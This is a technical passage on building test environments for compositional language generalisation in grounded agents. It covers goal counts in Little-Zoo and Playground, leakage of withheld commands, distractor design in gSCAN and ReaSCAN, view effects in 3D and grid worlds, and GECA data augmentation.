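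- A grown herbivore turns a baby carnivore into a grown one.
- Furniture does not combine with anything.

If the command is "grow lion" and the room contains water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, the agent first goes to the water, grasps it, goes to the seed and releases the water, which takes four actions. It then grasps the carrot, goes to the cow and releases the carrot, for a total of seven. Finally, it grasps the grown cow, goes to the lion and releases the cow, for a total of ten. Gaven and colleagues allow the agent 1.5 times as many actions as the shortest solution needs, so that the penalty for wandering is about the same on every kind of goal.

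In this world, categories also determine which goals are possible. "Grow desk" is impossible in any room. "Grow coyote" is impossible in a room with water, a baby coyote, a baby elephant and a baby cow, because there is no plant to feed to the elephant or the cow. An agent that rejects this goal has worked out where all three animals belong in the food chain.

Each goal combines a command with a room of four objects. The command uses one of two verbs and names one of 25 things (the 24 objects and water), and each of the four places in the room can hold any of the 25. This gives 2 × 25 × 25⁴ = 19,531,250 goals. A "grasp" goal is possible only if the named object is in the room, which happens with probability 1 − (24/25)⁴, or about 15%. Since half of the commands use "grasp", possible grasping goals are about 7.5% of the total. Growing a carnivore is the rarest case because it needs all four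 places, one each for the carnivore, the water, a plant and a herbivore.

| Kind of goal | Fewest actions | Share of all 19.5 million goals | Share in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | – | 92% | 80% |
| Grasp an object | 2 | 7.5% | 16% |
| Grow a plant | 4 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Grow a herbivore | 7 | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| Grow a carnivore | 10 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Gaven and colleagues report the first two figures in the third column, and the other three follow from the same count. Their main text describes the experimental mix as matching the full set of goals, but the appendix shows that it does not. They reduced the share of impossible goals because an agent exploring the full mix would have taken too long to find anything it could learn. Even so, a training set of 25,000 goals contains only about 25 that ask for a carnivore. An agent could ignore carnivore goals with almost no effect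 on its average score over all goals, so they tested it on 64 goals of each kind.

Little-Zoo makes the categories easier to handle than they appear, because the agent can release an object only where the release will have an effect. If the agent is holding a carrot while standing on the baby lion, the "release" action is not available, so the researcher never observes it trying to feed a carrot to a lion. Even an agent that chose at random among the available actions would release its water only on seeds. Playground allows mistaken feeding, so a researcher can count the errors.

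The simplest text version, in *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent no goals. Instead, a language model predicts what each action will change. The environment has water, five plants, three small herbivores (pig, cow and sheep) and three big ones (elephant, giraffe and rhinoceros). Water still grows plants. A small herbivore needs one grown plant and a big one needs two. The prompt lists the members of each category, so the task tests only whether the model can discover the consequences of actions, in this case the feeding rules.

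A second copy of the same model, Phi-3-mini, read records of what had happened and proposed rules in plain English. These rules improved the predictions, but Levy and colleagues report that the model had trouble producing abstract ones. A rule such as "a baby cow becomes a cow when it gets a carrot" explains a single observation, whereas a rule about small herbivores covers 15 pairs of animal and plant. Of the 168 actions in the test set, 120 were simple moves from one object to another and only 21 made something grow, so it matters that Levy and colleagues reported results separately for each kind of action.

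### How broader words undo a withheld command

A hierarchy makes it easy to give away the answer to a test by accident. If a researcher withholds "grow any plant", a broader phrase left in training may describe the same event. Colas and colleagues withheld 48 "grow" commands to test plants, but these do not include "grow any red thing", "grow any green thing" or "grow any blue thing", which also become true when a plant of the right colour grows. According to the paper, the partner gives every valid description except the test sentences. On this reading of the published lists, an agent that waters a blue rose receives the description "you grow any blue thing".

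Three of the 46 "grow" commands left in training would then reward an agent for growing plants. Colas and colleagues write that the descriptions never tell the agents that they could grow plants. Both can be true only if the environment's program makes an exception for plants in these three commands, and the paper does not mention one.

The leak, if it exists, probably had little effect. Before the agents began to invent goals, they brought plants food as often as water. An agent that had learned much from "grow any blue thing" would have brought water more often. The leak could still have helped the network that judges success, which correctly gave rewards for plants only when the agent brought water. But this network also receives the change in size as input, and may have learned from the animals alone that growing means getting bigger.

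The same check on two other tests in Playground finds more phrases left in training.

| Event | Commands it fulfils | Withheld | Left in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue rose grows | 7 | 6 | grow any blue thing |
| The agent grasps a blue fly | 7 | 4 | grasp any living_thing, grasp blue living_thing, grasp any blue thing |
| The agent grasps a red cat | 7 | 2 | grasp red cat, grasp any cat, grasp red living_thing, grasp any living_thing, grasp any red thing |

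These leftovers differ in importance. The "grasp any fly" test checks whether the agent can use a word it learned with one verb with another. Agents can pick up any object, so picking up a fly is not new to them, but the test of the word is still sound because the agent can't learn from "grasp any living_thing" which object is a fly. With "grow any plant", the consequence is part of what the test measures, and the agent learns exactly that consequence from a phrase that rewards it for watering plants.

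A researcher can find such leaks before training with a short procedure:

1. State the withheld event as a change in the world, such as "a plant grows", without using the grammar's own phrases.
2. List every version of the event. For plants in Playground there are 30, ten types in three colours.
3. Run the success check of every command in the grammar on each version, and collect the commands that come out true. For the 30 plant events there are 51.
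4. Compare this list with the training commands. In Playground 48 of the 51 are withheld, which leaves the three commands with "thing".
5. Withhold the remaining commands as well, or publish them with the results.
6. Check that every word and pattern needed for the test still occurs in training.

The last step is necessary because broad phrases describe other events too. Withholding "grow any blue thing" also removes a true description of a blue cow growing. Once all three such commands are withheld, "thing" never follows "grow" in training, so a later failure on "grow any blue thing" would have two possible causes. Keeping the phrase and having the partner omit it only when a plant has grown would be worse than the leak in Playground, because the agent treats every known sentence that the partner omits as false, and so would learn that "grow any blue thing" does not describe a blue rose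 growing.

Another option is to prevent the event itself, for example by never putting water in a training room that contains a plant. But the agent would then first see plants and water together in the test, and the new kind of room would be a confound. For Playground, the most practical choice is probably to leave the three commands in training and report them, along with the agent's success on "grow any blue thing" in rooms where the only blue object is a plant. If that success is high before the agent has practised any plant command, the agent has learned to grow plants through the broader phrase.

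A food chain leaks withheld commands into training in a different way, because fulfilling one command can involve fulfilling others. To grow a lion in Little-Zoo, an agent first grows a plant and a herbivore. If a researcher withheld "grow carrot" but kept "grow lion", the agent would still water the carrot seed whenever that was the only plant in the room. To keep the agent from growing herbivores during training, the researcher would have to withhold commands to grow carnivores too.

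The problem is easier to avoid when the training data consist of stored demonstrations, as in gSCAN. Six phrases can refer to a red square of size 3, since "square" can appear with or without "red" and with "small", "big" or neither. Ruis and colleagues removed every demonstration in which the verb was "push" and the target was a square of size 3, whatever words the command used, so they did not need to list the phrases. An agent that produces its own experience, like the one in Playground, has no stored demonstrations to filter in advance.

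### Familiar or arbitrary categories

To an agent trained from scratch, category names are arbitrary labels. The Playground agent would have learned just as well if Colas and colleagues had swapped the words "cat" and "lamp" throughout. Familiar names help people work with the grammar. Readers can see that "grow red lamp" is a strange command, or that "carnivorous" in the list of plants stands for a carnivorous plant. But familiar names can also lead readers to credit the agent with more than it has learned. An agent that can "grow any animal" has sorted ten codes into one group, and it doesn't need to know what animals are to do this.

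The choice matters more when the agent already knows English. As with "jump" in SCAN, withholding a fact such as "lions eat meat" does not make it new to a model trained on English text. Gaven and colleagues used familiar names because they wanted to study how agents generalise with common sense. Even with familiar names, the internal representations of the goals in their small language model showed no visible grouping by category until the model had practised.

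Familiar names can also conflict with the rules of the simulated world. Levy and colleagues class pigs as herbivores, although real pigs also eat meat. In Playground, a lion grows on water alone. A researcher could create such conflicts by shuffling objects between categories, so that lamps and cats need water and roses need food. An agent that then fails may have been unable to learn the new rule, or it may have learned the rule but still acted on its earlier knowledge.

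Invented names such as "dax" remove both the help and the conflict that come with familiar names, so the agent can rely only on its experience in the simulated world. However, they make the grammar harder for people to read, and the grammar can no longer be used to measure common sense. Familiar names are better for an agent trained from scratch because they have no drawback in that case. For a pretrained agent, a researcher can build the world twice with the same rules, once with familiar names and once with invented ones. The difference between the two scores gives an estimate of how much the agent's performance depends on prior knowledge.

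## Generating scenes and checking success

How much a command tests an agent's understanding depends on the scene. In a room where the only cup is red, an agent can carry out "grasp red cup" without knowing what "red" means. Experiments need thousands of scenes, so researchers generate them with a program, and its rules determine which words of a command the agent has to understand.

### Starting from the command

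The safest order is to choose the command first and build the scene around it. In Playground, for example, the simulated partner adds the objects the agent needs for its goal and fills the remaining places at random.

BabyAI's original generator works in the opposite order, scattering objects through the rooms and then choosing a mission (BabyAI's term for a command) to suit them. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) point out in *FOSSIL*, a study of agents that learn from flawed demonstrations, that this method cannot guarantee that every mission in a level requires the skill the level is meant to exercise. For example, a level about reaching objects in other rooms might include a mission whose object is in the agent's starting room.

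To get particular missions from such a generator, a researcher has to produce many and discard the rest. "Pick up" applies to keys, balls and boxes in six colours, so there are 18 combinations. If these are equally likely, one mission in 18 is to pick up a yellow box, and collecting 1,000 of them takes about 18,000 attempts. McCallum and colleagues instead rewrote the generator as BabyAI-XGen, which chooses the mission first, creates objects to fit it, and lets researchers configure the training and test levels separately. They used it to build levels for picking up objects and for putting one object next to another, with some pairs of colour and shape appearing only in the test.

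### Unique referents and useful distractors

Besides keeping the target unique, gSCAN's program adds an object of another size whenever the command has a size word. This object matches the rest of the phrase. For "the small square", Ruis and colleagues add a larger square of any colour, and for "the small yellow square" they add a larger yellow one. Their program builds a scene for "walk to the small red circle" as follows:

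1. It chooses the target, a red circle of size 1, 2 or 3.
2. It chooses a direction and a distance from the agent to the target, and draws a random pair of positions that fits them.
3. It adds a larger red circle.
4. It draws five of the eleven other combinations of colour and shape, and adds two objects of different sizes for each.

The finished scene has twelve objects. The program adds fewer objects when the phrase has no size word, so an agent that walks to a random object succeeds more often on short phrases.

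| Phrase | Objects in the scene | Success by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| "the square" | 2 | 50% |
| "the red square" | 6 | 16.7% |
| "the small square" or "the small red square" | 12 | 8.3% |

A score of 50% on "the square" therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, but the same score on "the small red square" does. An average over all commands mixes the three chance levels.

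Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used a simpler rule in their DeepMind experiments for *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. Each scene in their colour-shape task has two objects, a target and a distractor that shares either the target's colour or its shape. If the command is "Find a red ball", the distractor is a red object of another shape or a ball of another colour, so the agent needs both words.

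This rule lowers the score an agent can get by understanding only colour words. If half of the distractors share the target's colour, such an agent succeeds when the colours differ and guesses when they match, so it scores 75%. Hill and colleagues used ten colours and ten shapes. If they had drawn the distractor at random from the other 99 combinations, only nine would have shared the target's colour, and the same agent would have scored about 95%.

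Commands that name two objects need a different rule. In *MESA*, a set of simulated tests for robot arms, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a robot from working out its task just by looking at the table. For "put the apple in the basket", their program starts with the apple and the basket. It then adds an object that some training command puts in a basket, and a container or surface that some training command puts an apple in or on. It keeps adding objects in this way, based on those already chosen, until the table has enough. Every scene allows several commands that the robot has practised, so the robot can identify the right one only from the words.

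### Random positions and rejected scenes

If an object always appears in the same place, an agent can learn where to reach and ignore the name. LIBERO, an older robot benchmark, confines each object to its own small region of the table. According to Wilcox and colleagues, recent robot models succeed on more than 98% of LIBERO's tasks, but almost never succeed on later benchmarks that keep its training data and change the test conditions. In MESA, an object can start anywhere on the table. The program places objects in order of size, drawing random positions for each one until it doesn't overlap those already placed. Playground also starts objects at random positions where they don't touch each other.

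A researcher can also test for memorised positions. One level of *RoboFollow* (2026), another set of robot tests, keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' positions. A different level keeps the layout but recombines the attributes in the instruction, and a final level changes both. A robot that fails only when the objects have moved has probably memorised where they were.

Random generation also produces repeats. Ruis and colleagues treat two gSCAN examples as the same if the command, the correct actions and the target's location all match. By this measure, the 367,933 training examples contain 76,033 distinct ones, so each occurs almost five times on average. Repeats within the training set do little harm, but an agent can solve a test scene from memory if it has seen that scene in training. The program should therefore reject any test scene that matches a training scene under Ruis and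 colleagues' definition. Comparing whole scenes would miss some repeats, because moving an irrelevant distractor changes the scene but not the answer.

### Conditions for success

Most environments check success with a condition on the state of the world, whereas gSCAN checks the agent's actions.

| Command | Environment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| find a helicopter | 3D room (Hill and colleagues) | The agent stays within 2 metres of the helicopter and looks at it for five time steps without lifting it |
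| lift a helicopter | 3D room (Hill and colleagues) | The helicopter stays more than 0.5 metres up for 2 seconds |
| grow red cat | Playground | The size of a red cat has changed since the start of the episode |
| open the box and put the apple in it and close it | MESA | The box is closed and the apple is inside |
| walk to the red square cautiously | gSCAN | The agent's actions match the correct sequence |

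The success conditions distinguish the verbs and exclude accidents. An object that the agent briefly knocks into the air does not count as lifted, and a passing glance does not count as finding. "Find" forbids lifting, since otherwise an agent that lifted everything would fulfil both commands. MESA's condition leaves out the word "open" because the robot cannot get the apple into a closed box.

The success conditions also determine whether an agent gets a second try. Hill and colleagues end the episode without a reward as soon as the agent finds or lifts the wrong object. In Playground, the partner checks only the final state, so an agent told to grasp the cat can pick up a lamp, drop it and still succeed if it is holding the cat at the end. Rewarding only the final state therefore gives less information about whether the agent understood the noun from the start.

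Conditions on the world can detect wrong outcomes as well as right ones. For each scene, Wilcox and colleagues list the other tasks that the robot could complete there. Their example scene for the apple and the box has 17 entries, such as putting the tomato on the tray (one of them, putting the pan on itself, can never come true). If S is the share of runs in which the robot completes the right task and D the share in which it completes a wrong one, the language following rate is

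L = S / (S + D)

For π0.5, the strongest of the robot models trained, S was 62.8% and L was 87.6% on familiar single-arm tasks. This means the robot completed a wrong task in about 9% of runs and no task in about 28%. Most of its failures were not simple confusions between objects, though a robot that completes nothing may also have misunderstood the command.

In gSCAN, the agent reads the command and the starting scene, then writes out all its actions at once. Ruis and colleagues count a run as correct only if the whole sequence is right. They trained their networks to travel horizontally and then vertically, but accept either order in the test. For a target three cells west and two cells south, only two of the ten shortest routes pass. All ten would pass if the test checked only the agent's final position.

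Exact match suits adverbs but is too coarse for everything else. In one test, the target lay to the south-west, a direction the agent never had to travel in training. The agent scored 0%, although it ended in the target's row or column 63% of the time. It had usually walked far enough in one direction and then failed to turn. Researchers who use exact match should also record where the agent stopped, because the score alone would not distinguish this agent from one that walked at random.

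### ReaSCAN's criticism of gSCAN

Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021) argue in *ReaSCAN* that a model can succeed in gSCAN without interpreting the structure of the command, and often without using the full phrase. A gSCAN command contains at most one word of each kind, so word order carries no information. The scrambled command "cautiously square red the to walk" still identifies one action and one object. Playground's "grasp red cat" can also be scrambled without losing its meaning. But scrambling BabyAI's "put the yellow key next to a green ball" makes it unclear which object goes next to which.

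Wu and colleagues also examined the scenes in gSCAN's test of the withheld phrase "yellow square". Only 62.7% of the test examples required both "yellow" and "square" to identify the target. In the rest, one word was enough, for instance because nothing else in the scene was yellow. For the test in which red squares are targets for the first time, the figure was 62.5%.

These figures follow almost exactly from the way gSCAN's program draws distractors. Apart from yellow squares, there are eleven combinations of colour and shape, of which two are yellow and three are squares. The program draws five of the eleven, which gives 462 possible sets. Of these, 126 contain nothing yellow, 56 contain no squares, and 6 contain neither.

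| Distractors in the scene | What the model needs | Expected from the drawing rule | Measured by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another yellow object and another square | Both words | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Another square, nothing else yellow | "Yellow" alone | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Another yellow object, no other square | "Square" alone | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| Neither | Either word | 1.3% | 1.4% |

A program that always included another yellow object and another square would make both words necessary in every scene.

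Other distractors in gSCAN have no effect on the correct actions. For "the small red circle", only the two red circles matter, so the program could change or rearrange the other ten objects.

ReaSCAN keeps gSCAN's grid, verbs and adverbs but adds relative clauses, as in "walk to the square that is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle". The clauses use six relations: same row, same column, same colour, same shape, same size and "inside of". Wu and colleagues choose distractors that catch particular mistakes in reading such a command:

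- A square in the right column but the wrong row, or the reverse, catches a model that uses only one of the clauses.
- Further objects make a different square the answer if the model swaps attributes, so that it looks for a red cylinder and a small blue circle. They catch a model that ignores word order.
- Others make a different square the answer if the model gets one attribute wrong, for example by looking for a blue circle instead of a blue cylinder.
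- If none of these fits, the program adds random objects.

More distractors make it more likely that a second object fits the command by accident. To check for this, the program turns each scene into a graph, with a node for every object and a labelled link for every relation between two objects. It also turns the command into a small graph and searches for it in the scene graph. If more than one object could be the target, the program discards the scene and generates another for the same command.

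Because an object is more likely to fit inside a large box than a small one, this rejection keeps more scenes with large boxes, which makes small sizes rarer than large ones in ReaSCAN. Any generator that discards scenes can create such a bias, and researchers can detect it by counting the sizes, colours and positions in the remaining scenes.

Wu and colleagues trained both the recurrent network that Ruis and colleagues had used for gSCAN and a graph network, which passes information between the objects in a scene and was the best model on gSCAN at the time. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that each network got exactly right when no combination was withheld from training.

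| Commands | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| One relative clause | 61.3 | 97.2 |
| Two relative clauses | 52.8 | 96.9 |
| Two relative clauses, random distractors only | 89.8 | 98.0 |

The last two rows use the same kind of command and differ only in the distractors. With random distractors, the recurrent network seemed able to handle two relative clauses, but its score fell by 37 points when the distractors were carefully chosen. That drop is much larger than the lower score's standard deviation of 14.6 across three runs. The graph network lost only about one point, so better distractors do not make a task hard for every model.

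They then withheld particular combinations and trained both networks on all three kinds of command together. For comparison, the recurrent network scored 79.0% and the graph network 99.0% on a random split of the same data.

| Withheld from training | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4 | 92.3 |
| Red squares as targets, and the phrase "red square" | 14.7 | 42.1 |
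| The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0 | 87.5 |
| Certain pairs of objects in the same command | 52.2 | 69.7 |
| "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.4 | 52.8 |
| Commands with a third clause joined by "and" | 49.7 | 57.0 |
| Commands with one relative clause inside another | 25.7 | 22.1 |

The graph network had done well on most of gSCAN's tests of new combinations, and Wu and colleagues conclude that those results overestimated its abilities. This is plausible, but ReaSCAN changed the commands and the distractors at the same time, and the experiment with random distractors did not cover the withheld combinations. So it is unclear how much better distractors and harder language each contributed to the lower scores.

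ReaSCAN's scenes also lack some distractors, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A complete set for a command with two relative clauses could require more than 600 objects, but their scenes have at most 16. About 60% of the scenes for such commands contain a distractor that the program added to catch a mistake about a single attribute. In some of the others, a model may not need every word of the command to carry it out.

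Easy distractors cast more doubt on high gSCAN scores than on low ones, because they can help a model pass but cannot explain why it fails. Some of gSCAN's tests, including those of new directions, new adverbs and longer action sequences, hardly depend on distractors, because the difficulty lies in the route rather than the choice of object. Wu and colleagues did not repeat them, since ReaSCAN changes little about them. The test of "small" is also sound in one respect, because every scene contains a larger object for comparison. Researchers can correct the problem in the tests of yellow and red squares by scoring only the scenes in which the model needs both the colour and the shape word, which requires no new data.

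### How the choice of world changes the scores

Even with the same commands and distractor rules, scores can depend on how the agent sees the world. Hill and colleagues compared a 3D room, seen from the agent's own position, with a flat 9 × 9 grid seen from above. In the grid, the agent has four actions and picks up an object by moving onto its cell. In the 3D room, it has 26 actions, and a command such as "find a toothbrush" takes about 20 decisions, compared with six in the grid.

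In their putting task, the agent practised lifting ten objects and putting three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven on the bed. In the colour-shape task, it learned 96 of the 100 combinations of colour and shape, and the test used red and green hats and ice lollies. They trained five agents in each condition. The table shows the mean share of successful runs and, for the test, the standard deviation across the five agents.

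| Task | World | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Grid | 0.99 | 0.91 ± 0.09 |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 0.98 | 0.97 ± 0.04 |
| Putting | Grid | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Putting | Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| Putting | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

The difference in the colour-shape task is not statistically significant (p = 0.20), so with five agents per condition it could be due to chance. There is a clear difference between the grid and the 3D room in the putting task, even though the agents had learned the training commands almost perfectly in both. In the grid, agents put the wrong object on the bed or ran out of time.

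Most of this difference disappeared when Hill and colleagues kept the grid but limited the agent's view to the 5 × 5 cells around it. Training became harder, but the test score rose from 0.40 to 0.60.

In the new view, the agent always appeared in the same place in the picture and could no longer see the whole room. To separate these two changes, Hill and colleagues gave other agents a centred view large enough to show the whole room. These agents scored 0.64, so the benefit did not come from hiding part of the room. Another possible explanation was that a carried object covers the agent in the fixed view, making it hard for the agent to tell where it is. However, making the agent visible behind the object did not help, with a score of 0.38. Hill and colleagues conclude that an agent does better when it always appears in the same place in its own view.

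Another experiment compared an agent that had to walk to the correct object in a 3D room with a network that saw only the first frame of each episode and had to answer "left" or "right". Both received the same colour-shape commands and had the same architecture apart from the last layer. On the withheld combinations, the agent scored 1.00 and the network 0.80. If the two kinds of distractor were equally common, an agent that understood only one of the two words could reach 0.75, so the network's score is only slightly better than that.

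Hill and colleagues attribute the gap to the many views of each object that a moving agent collects, which work like extra training data. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the network learned from correct answers and the agent from rewards, and the network saw the objects only from a distance. The network also scored lower on the training commands, at 0.95 against the agent's 1.00.

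These results make failures in grid worlds harder to interpret. An agent that scores 0.40 on new combinations in a grid seen from above may do much better with a centred view of the same grid. Changing the view takes little work, so a researcher can test both views before concluding that a network cannot combine familiar words.

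## Withholding colour and object combinations

Colour and object words are the easiest to test in new combinations, because in most grammars any colour can go with any object. The tomato grid at the start withheld one cell out of nine. Larger experiments usually withhold a whole block, and the researcher must decide whether the agent should miss the words, the chance to use the object as a target, or any sight of the object.

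### The four-block design

In their colour-shape task, Hill and colleagues divided ten colours into a group of eight and a group of two, and did the same with ten shapes. Crossing the groups gives four blocks of colour-shape combinations. The agent trains on three blocks and is tested on the fourth.

| | TV, ball, balloon, cake, can, cassette, chair, guitar | hat, ice lolly |
|---|---|---|
| **black, magenta, blue, cyan, yellow, grey, pink, orange** | training (64 combinations) | training (16) |
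| **red, green** | training (16) | test (4) |

The agents practise "red" with eight shapes and "hat" in eight colours, but never "red hat". As in the tomato grid, the words in a withheld pair get slightly less practice than the others. The agents still scored above 0.9 on the test block in both the grid and the 3D room.

With at least two colours and two shapes in the test block, the researcher can also rule out success by elimination. Suppose an agent has memorised the 96 training phrases as wholes, without learning what "red" or "hat" means. Told to find a red hat in a room with a red hat and a blue hat, it knows which object is called "blue hat", so it takes the other one and always succeeds. If the distractor is a green hat or a red ice lolly, both objects in the room are unfamiliar and the agent can only guess. These distractors come from the test block, so a researcher who withholds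 only one combination cannot build such a room.

Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this test at DeepMind, described in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. They kept the withheld colour and object pairs out of the training scenes and used other withheld pairs as the distractors in the test.

The result for colours and shapes seems fairly robust in agents that learn by acting. *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) also reports success on held-out combinations. Agents that first learned invariant concepts, such as a colour regardless of shape, learned the training combinations about 100 times faster and the test combinations about 20 times faster. Researchers comparing two agents should therefore give both the same practice with single colours and shapes.

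### Withholding the phrase, the target or the object

"The agent has never met a red hat" can mean several things, and each leaves the agent with different experience.

| What training lacks | What the agent still gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase | Practice with the object as a target, under other names | Yellow squares in gSCAN |
| The object as a target | Sight of the object as a distractor | Red squares in gSCAN |
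| The object in any scene | Practice with its colour and its shape on other objects | The collecting task of Hill and colleagues |

If only the phrase is missing from training, the agent knows what the object looks like and how to act on it, so a failure suggests that it did not understand the phrase. If the object is missing too, an agent that sees pixels may fail because it does not recognise it. This problem is smaller in gSCAN and Playground, whose agents receive colour and shape as separate numbers.

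If red squares appear in training only as distractors, the agent can learn that a red square is always the wrong answer, a rule that is false in the test.

Hill and colleagues used a collecting task to test how well an agent handles entirely new objects. They placed eight objects in a grid, four each of two kinds that differed in either colour or shape. The agent earned a point for each object of the correct kind, and the episode ended if it took a wrong one. Half of the colour-shape combinations appeared in training, as targets or distractors, and the other half appeared only in the test.

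Some agents received the name of the correct kind, such as "red square". Others received no words and had to work out the correct kind from whether their first choice was rewarded. Hill and colleagues compared the two groups only on episodes in which the first choice was correct. The agents without words did worse at first in both training and test, but the gap became negligible with more training. Both groups did far better than chance on the new combinations. Some of the success in colour-shape tests may therefore come from seeing that two unfamiliar objects are alike, which needs no language. A version without words could serve as a control in studies of language.

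### Yellow squares and red squares in gSCAN

Ruis and colleagues withheld a phrase from training in one test and a target object in another. In the first test, yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the command always calls them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". Every test command adds the word "yellow". Blue squares, which the researchers did not restrict, are the target in 33,250 training examples, and the command names their colour in 16,630. The agent therefore gets about as much practice with uncoloured phrases for yellow squares as for blue ones, and lacks only phrases that call a square yellow.

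Red squares are never the target in training, however the command describes them, though they often appear as background objects. The test uses all six phrases that can refer to a red square, from "the square" to "the small red square".

The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, with the standard deviation across three runs. The baseline is a recurrent network trained from scratch. The last column adds GECA, a method for enlarging the training data.

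| Test | Baseline | With GECA |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 87.60 ± 1.19 |
| Yellow squares | 54.96 ± 39.39 | 34.92 ± 39.30 |
| Red squares | 23.51 ± 21.82 | 78.77 ± 6.63 |

These scores date from 2020, and later models do much better. The model in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) reached 99% on yellow squares and 80% on red ones. The earlier scores are still useful for showing how the two kinds of withholding differ.

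Results vary so much between runs that the two scores for yellow squares are hard to tell apart. The scores for red squares are more informative when split by phrase.

| Phrase for the red square | Random choice | Baseline | With GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the red square" | 16.67 | 8.48 | 97.95 |
| "the small red square" | 8.33 | 13.09 | 78.64 |
| "the big red square" | 8.33 | 11.03 | 77.88 |
| "the square" | 50 | 52.92 | 95.09 |
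| "the small square" | 8.33 | 27.13 | 66.26 |
| "the big square" | 8.33 | 22.96 | 68.09 |

On "the red square" the baseline did only half as well as an agent choosing at random, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three runs. Ruis and colleagues say the network failed because it cannot form a meaningful representation of an object it has never had as a target. That would explain a score at chance, but not one below it. The network may have learned to avoid red squares, because they appeared in training scenes but were never the target.

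An example from Gao and colleagues fits this explanation. When told to go to a small red square, the baseline attended to two small blue squares and went to one of them. Gao and colleagues say this mistake is common when the scene contains similar objects that were targets in training.

When the command refers to "the square", the scene contains two objects and only one is a square, so an agent that understood the noun would always succeed, whatever the colour. The baseline averaged only 53%, and its results varied widely between runs.

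Ruis and colleagues also recorded the network's attention, the weights that show which grid cells it relies on most. On the random split, attention was highest on the target in 94% of episodes. When the network failed on yellow squares, attention was highest on the target in only 0.08% of episodes, so it nearly always chose the wrong object. When it failed on red squares, the figure was 47%, and in those episodes the network seems to have located the target but still produced a wrong sequence.

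### How GECA works and why it helps with only one test

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, introduced GECA as a way of making a learner reuse familiar parts without changing its network. The method creates new training examples by swapping pieces of old ones. Suppose the data contain three sentences, two of them with invented words:

- The cat sang.
- The wug sang.
- The cat daxed.

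"Cat" and "wug" both occur in "The … sang", so GECA treats them as interchangeable and adds "The wug daxed". It does not add "The sang daxed", because "cat" and "sang" never occur in the same place.

To state the rule in general, call a piece of an example a fragment, and call what remains after its removal a template. Write t/f for template t with fragment f in the gap. If the data contain

- t₁/f₁,
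- t₁′/f₁, where t₁′ is a different template from t₁, and
- t₂/f₂, where t₁ and t₂ have the same words around the gap,

then GECA adds t₁′/f₂. Here t₁ and t₂ are both "The … sang", f₁ is "cat", f₂ is "wug", and t₁′ is "The … daxed". A fragment can consist of separate pieces and can include parts of both the command and the answer. In SCAN, "walk" with WALK is one fragment and "jump" with JUMP is another. Both occur alone as complete examples, so GECA can turn "walk thrice" into "jump thrice" and make the same change in the actions.

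On SCAN's "jump" split, GECA added only 395 examples to the original 12,620, and the accuracy of a small recurrent network rose from 0% to 87%. Only 5% of the test examples were among the additions, so the network did not simply memorise the answers. On the "around right" split, accuracy rose from 0% to 82%. Andreas points out that GECA could not create any new uses of "jump" without the three examples in which "run", "walk" and "look" stand alone.

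Andreas also calls the rule "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language. Words that share one context often cannot replace each other elsewhere. The method helps when its mistakes do less harm than the shortage of data.

To use GECA on gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues joined each command to a description of its target object and let the method swap pieces of both. They then changed the command and the object in the training examples to match, but left the actions as they were. In their example, "walk to a red circle" becomes "walk to a red square", and a red square replaces the circle. By their counts, no command in the enlarged training set names a red square by its colour.

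| Object | Examples with it as target: original | Examples with it as target: with GECA | Command names its colour: original | Command names its colour: with GECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 83,887 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow square | 16,725 | 10,936 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 33,670 | 16,854 | 16,816 | 0 |
| Blue square | 33,250 | 16,481 | 16,630 | 5,601 |

Without GECA, the agent saw red squares only as distractors in training. GECA made them the target in 22% of all training examples, and the score on red squares rose from 24% to 79%. Yellow squares were already targets, but the training commands never mentioned their colour. GECA did not add commands that did, and it cut the number of yellow targets by a third.

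GECA's swaps also removed all 16,816 commands in the original set that named a red circle by its colour, and accuracy on the random split fell by ten points. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to GECA's assumption that phrases in similar contexts can replace each other, which often fails in a grounded task. For example, swapping "push" for "pull" changes the correct actions.

With GECA, red squares and yellow squares are both frequent targets whose colour is never named, yet the network scored 98% on "the red square" and 35% on the yellow-square test. This gap remains unexplained, but it may arise because the network had nearly eight times as many red targets as yellow ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the many commands that call yellow squares just "square". To find the cause, a researcher could give both colours the same number of targets whose colour is not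 named and train more than three runs.

### A new pairing and a new word in Playground

Colas and colleagues withheld three pairings of colour and object: blue door, red tree and green dog. The test consists of four commands: "grasp blue door", "grasp red tree", "grasp green dog" and "grow green dog". For another test, they withheld the word "flower", which removed eight commands, four with "grasp" and four with "grow".

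The agent did very well on the new pairings without further training, but failed on "flower". The two tests measure different abilities. The agent can carry out "grasp red tree" by combining what it learned about "red" from other red things with what it learned about "tree" from blue and green trees. Nothing in training connects the word "flower" to any object, so the agent has no learned meaning to combine with "red".

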